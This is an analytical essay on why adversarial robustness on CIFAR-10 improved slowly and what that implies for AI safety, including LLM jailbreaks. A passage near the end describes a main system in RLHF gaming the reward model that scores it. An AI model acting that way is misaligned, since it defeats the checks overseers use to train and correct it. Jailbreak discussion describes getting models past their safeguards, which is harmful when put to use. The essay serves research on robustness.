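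### What forecasters expected

It is easy to call progress disappointing in hindsight. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and his group started a contest that recorded expectations in advance. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published result on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One of the four was CIFAR-10 robust accuracy. The others were MATH, a set of mathematics problems, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and Something Something v2, which tests the recognition of actions in videos. The first results came in June 2022:

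| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Result (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 |

Robust accuracy was the only measure to fall short of the forecast. The 66.6% record was set in March 2021, so there had been no progress since the contest began. The forecasters had predicted a slower rise than in the past, about 4.4 points a year compared with 6.0 from June 2017 to March 2021.

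Still, the miss was modest. The result was inside the forecasters' 90% interval, while the MATH and MMLU results were outside theirs. The record also moves in jumps, so the deadline matters a great deal. The record passed 70.4% in 2023, so the same forecast would have been slightly too low if the contest had closed at the end of that year. The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline, so a deadline one day earlier would have excluded it.

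The stakes were also low, with a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 participants. But a better-paid group of forecasters whom Steinhardt hired separately also underestimated MATH, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the larger misses.

By the contest's last deadline, in June 2025, the robustness record was 73.71%, only 3.3 points above the level forecast for three years earlier. Carlini and colleagues note that accuracy on MMLU had reached 90% by 2024. Carlini described a similar disappointment in his talk. When he plotted the robustness record up to 2020, it seemed to be rising steadily, and extending the line suggested about 90% by the time he spoke. He had plotted log-odds, which already allows for gains in accuracy getting smaller near 100%.

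Steinhardt found the first results somewhat worrying, because capabilities seemed to be advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. But the comparison is weak evidence about effort. MATH and MMLU scores rose with general-purpose language models, on which companies were spending heavily for other reasons. Nobody was spending on that scale to make CIFAR-10 classifiers robust. The contest shows that the field fell behind informed expectations, but not whether more work would have helped.

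### Whether the problem resists effort

The bleakest explanation is that work of any kind hardly improves robust accuracy. The best evidence is from entries trained only on the original 50,000 images. Between October 2020 and 2024, the best score among them rose by one point, while the list of papers grew by thousands. For years, new methods have added very little for anyone restricted to those images.

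The evidence suggests that once the data and the network are fixed, further work on losses, schedules and training attacks improves robust accuracy little. Changing the training images, however, has raised the record by several points each time.

Robust accuracy has improved more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though researchers use CIFAR-100 less. Between the 2019 record and the 2023 result of Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy rose 14.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.2 on CIFAR-10, or 0.63 and 0.49 in log-odds. The same ingredients evidently raised both, so the many papers tuned to CIFAR-10 seem to have given it no special advantage. The comparison is weak evidence about total effort, though, because work on CIFAR-100 used most of what CIFAR-10 research had produced.

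### Whether effort pays only through data and compute

On this explanation, effort improves robust accuracy considerably, but only when it goes into better images, larger networks and longer training. This explanation fits the record since 2020 better than any other. Bartoldson and colleagues used much the same method as the 2023 scaling study, but with more compute and far better images, and scored nearly 14 points higher than a network from that study. No change of method on the original images came close to that gain in those years.

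Another year of a graduate student's time spent on a new loss function would probably raise the record robust accuracy very little. The same money spent on generating images and training a larger network might raise it by a percentage point or more. Few of the papers came from companies, so the field did a great deal of work on methods and not much on scaling up data and networks. Scaling has diminishing returns too, and they fall steeply near human-level performance, which is estimated to require $10^{30}$ FLOPs.

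Much of this progress also came from outside the field. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini announced a result on certified robustness for ImageNet that he said had surprised him most. He asked who would win, "six years of researchers" training robust networks or "one diffusion model". The developers of diffusion models had not been trying to make classifiers robust.

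The gain from generated images depended on adversarial training as well as on the generators. Ordinary training leaves a classifier with almost no robustness however many images it sees, and adversarial training on 50,000 photographs levels off below 60%. Adversarial training with generated images reaches 74%. In the notation above, the value of $z$ depends on $w$, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them. The specialists' early work became more valuable because of inputs that arrived later, and no count of papers at the time could have shown this.

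Even if most gains come from better image generators and chips developed outside the field, researchers still have to learn how to use them, which is a reason not to pause the work until they improve. Somebody had to find out that generated images help, and how many to mix in. A small group that keeps testing new inputs may get most of the benefit, which suggests that the first few researchers in a field like this matter far more than the last few hundred.

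### Whether most of the effort was wasted

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame the slow progress largely on how researchers worked. They argue that researchers focused narrowly on improving benchmark numbers, without rigorous evaluation, and so produced many improvised defences. Later tests found flaws in most of these, often using attacks that already existed when the defences were published, and the defences left no solid foundation for further work. If this is right, the number of papers greatly overstates the useful effort, and good work produced much larger gains than the average improvement in robust accuracy per paper suggests.

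In his talk, Carlini described an extreme case, a defence that had appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The defence had 92% clean accuracy, but when he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that follows the gradient towards higher loss should not improve a classifier's accuracy. Carlini reversed the sign, a one-character change in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

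Nobody knows how much of the effort went into defences that don't work. Published attacks have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences, out of perhaps 1,652 papers that propose one. Most of the others have not been carefully tested. Researchers chose the thirty-odd because they looked interesting or suspicious, so their failure rate is weak evidence about the rest.

The results suggest that poor evaluation was not the main obstacle. If it had been, progress should have sped up from 2020, when AutoAttack and RobustBench gave researchers a fairly reliable test that was easy to run. Among entries that used no outside photographs, progress did speed up a little, but generated images account for that. The 40 entries from 2021 and 2022 passed a standard test, and nearly all of them used some form of adversarial training, but together they barely raised the record.

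Some of the effort spent on failed defences was useful, because breaking them produced BPDA, the use of EOT against randomized defences, and eventually AutoAttack, without which the leaderboard would mean little. In his 2022 slides, Carlini asked whether the field had made zero progress and answered "Obviously not", because researchers who try hard now know how to evaluate a defence correctly. In his 2020 essay, he wrote that he wouldn't complain about defences from before 2018, when the field was still immature. That excuse is much harder to make for a paper published in the 2020s.

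### Whether the target was badly set

Carlini also suggested to the alignment researchers that robust accuracy may have plateaued because the problem was too hard. It assumes an attacker who sees the whole model and can alter every pixel. Real attackers rarely have such freedom, so the field might have made more progress by focusing on them. His 2022 slides separate general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. He added that "we still have a chance" only for the last.

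The target is also faulty because some attacked images no longer show the labelled object, so nobody could reach 100%. The highest sensible score is about 93%, according to the 2024 human study. That limit can't explain why the record stopped at 74%, almost 20 points lower.

The measured returns are slow whether robust accuracy was too hard a target or the wrong one, but the reason affects how much they matter. If the target was merely too hard, the slow returns are weak evidence of how easily researchers could protect an actual product. If it was the wrong target altogether, even a steep rise in robust accuracy would have been worth little.

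The slides also compare the field with symmetric-key cryptography, which took less than six years to reach AES, a cipher Carlini calls "basically perfect". Cryptographers had a target at least as demanding, since an attacker may know everything about a cipher except the key. The difficulty of the target therefore doesn't fully explain slow progress. But a cipher's designers choose every operation in it, and no one has that control over what a trained network learns from photographs.

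### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These explanations overlap, and each probably accounts for part of the record. Some experiments could show how large the parts are.

The cheapest experiment would train a network with the 2017 objective of Mądry and colleagues and early stopping, but with the images, architecture and compute of the 2024 record. If it scored 72%, nearly all the progress since 2017 would have come from inputs. If it scored 65%, improved methods would have contributed much more than the entries trained on the original images suggest. Rice and colleagues did a small version of this, without the later images, when they stopped the original method early and matched TRADES.

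The reverse experiment would keep the method and increase the compute. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts about 78% accuracy under PGD for a run that uses the best existing generator and $10^{23}$ FLOPs, about 70 times the compute of their record run. A score near 78% would confirm that more compute still improves accuracy at the predicted rate, while a much lower score would support the view that more effort of any kind does little to solve the problem.

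To measure the return on researchers' time, a funder could offer a large prize for the best classifier trained on a fixed set of images with a fixed amount of compute. A second prize of a different size, with the same compute limit and a comparable dataset, would attract a different amount of effort. Comparing the results would give a better estimate of what extra effort achieves than the historical record can, although prizes pull effort away from other work and the two datasets would never match exactly.

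To estimate how much effort was wasted, researchers could take a random sample of defence papers and have experts attack each defence properly. This used to take days of skilled work per paper. In March 2025, in the first tests of their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found that the best automated agent broke 21% of the real defences. Better agents may soon make such a survey practical, although getting old code to run may remain harder than attacking the defences.

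None of these would show whether higher robust accuracy was worth pursuing. That would require testing whether classifiers with higher robust accuracy also better resist the attacks that real systems face.

### What critics and optimists make of the record

People who call the record a failure and people who call it a success mostly agree on the numbers. Optimists point out that classifiers went from almost no robustness to 44% in 2017 and 74% in 2024, while clean accuracy also rose. Errors under attack fell by more than half in those seven years, from 56% to 26%. Pessimists point out that about a quarter of the answers under attack are still wrong, even though the test covers only tiny images and a narrow kind of attack, and a person recognizes these objects with little trouble.

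Carlini told the alignment researchers that over nine thousand papers had brought "very limited progress on this one small problem". His remark that the field had plateaued is a little too strong for the years he was describing, since the record was still rising until April 2024, but it fits the period since then better.

FAR.AI, a non-profit organization for AI safety research, gave a more measured judgement in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It rates the tractability of adversarial robustness as low to medium, because intense attention from researchers had brought only modest progress. It also gives rough probabilities for when robustness will be solved, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning systems that change the world on a very large scale:

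| Outcome | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20 |
| Solved afterwards | 45 |
| Never solved | 35 |

The group therefore thought it more likely than not that someone would eventually solve the problem. But the standard for "solved" is deliberately low here. It allows many smaller errors as long as attackers can't in practice exploit the system to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet this standard with a classifier that scores well below 90% on RobustBench, and a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that it does.

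FAR.AI based its rating on past returns, but part of its argument concerns what additional work would achieve. The group expected that researchers had already found the easy improvements. It preferred to work on alignment methods that tolerate flawed components, since few people were doing so. This reasoning holds even if robustness can still be improved, as long as an additional researcher would achieve more elsewhere.

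### Carrying the lesson to other safety problems

The step from CIFAR-10 to other problems needs an argument of its own, and the critics make different ones.

Carlini's argument is partly logical. If a safety problem includes adversarial examples as a special case, solving it means solving adversarial examples too, and past results give little reason to expect that. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't have this property. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the problem requires success against every input an attacker could find. That assumption doesn't hold for a developer who can detect attacks, limit the number of attempts or accept an occasional failure.

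He also argued for studying attackers even where no human enemy is expected, because if a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its user, it won't happen by chance either. Robustness to the worst case would therefore be valuable, but less robustness may still be useful, since a failure that takes an expert a week to find may be very rare in ordinary use.

FAR.AI also worries about attacks by AI systems themselves. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system use a second model to train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the main system's answers, and the main system learns to raise its score. It may do so by finding answers that the reward model scores too highly, much as PGD finds images that a classifier misclassifies. FAR.AI rates this risk as high, but lower for methods in which the main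 system only imitates examples and is not rewarded for fooling a second model.

Applying the CIFAR-10 record to this case assumes that training searches for errors about as effectively as a deliberate attack does. FAR.AI points out that the search may be fairly weak, and that the main system may know little about the model that checks it. The group's best evidence that the difficulty extends beyond images comes from Go. It used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute to train an opponent that beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, in 97% of games. The opponent's tricks also worked against other Go programs. Being better than people at a task evidently doesn't make a system robust, so progress in general capability can't be relied on to make up for the missing effort.

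Rando and colleagues extend the lesson to language models and warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. They argue that people who can't solve carefully defined problems have "little hope of addressing the broader, fuzzier challenges". They list seven ways in which problems with language models are harder than the old ones, and say six of them apply to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, attackers face no limit like the 8/255 budget, and human experts still find better attacks than automatic methods do. Companies also change their models without notice, so researchers can't reliably repeat each other's tests.

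The paper's wording has since become stronger. It appeared at ICML 2026 as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and the warning in its abstract about another decade of work now reads "may be failing" instead of "may fail". The rest of the abstract's argument is the same.

The argument depends on the assumption that a problem that is simpler to state will also be easier to make progress on. Steinhardt's contest gives reason to doubt this, because how hard the problems looked to people was a poor guide to which one would respond to the effort and money being spent. A small child can tell a cat from a dog under an 8/255 attack, while few adults can solve most of the problems in MATH. Yet within a year, results on MATH had improved far more than expected, and robust accuracy had not improved.

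Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier must still label a picture of guacamole as guacamole, but a language model can refuse in every context to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Another objection is that several layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough in practice. They accept that such layers protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are very hard to test.

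They also consider the claim that newer models are harder to attack. They grant that this may be true on average but doubt that it holds in the worst case. Canale's results on text classifiers, where the compute needed for a fixed level of robustness grew more slowly than model size, suggest that effort can bring better returns for text than it did for images.

When asked after his talk, Carlini agreed that text might be the easier case, since a prompt has far fewer possible variations than an image with a million continuous values. He was more worried about measurement. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. Because of the same difficulty, Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to split the problem into parts that can be measured, use open models and keep shared leaderboards,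 much as RobustBench did for images.

This difference makes it harder to judge how much effort affects progress in the newer field. The CIFAR-10 record is informative because thousands of researchers worked to improve one number that outsiders could check. Without such a number, ten thousand papers could bring large gains or none, and the paper count would be the same either way.
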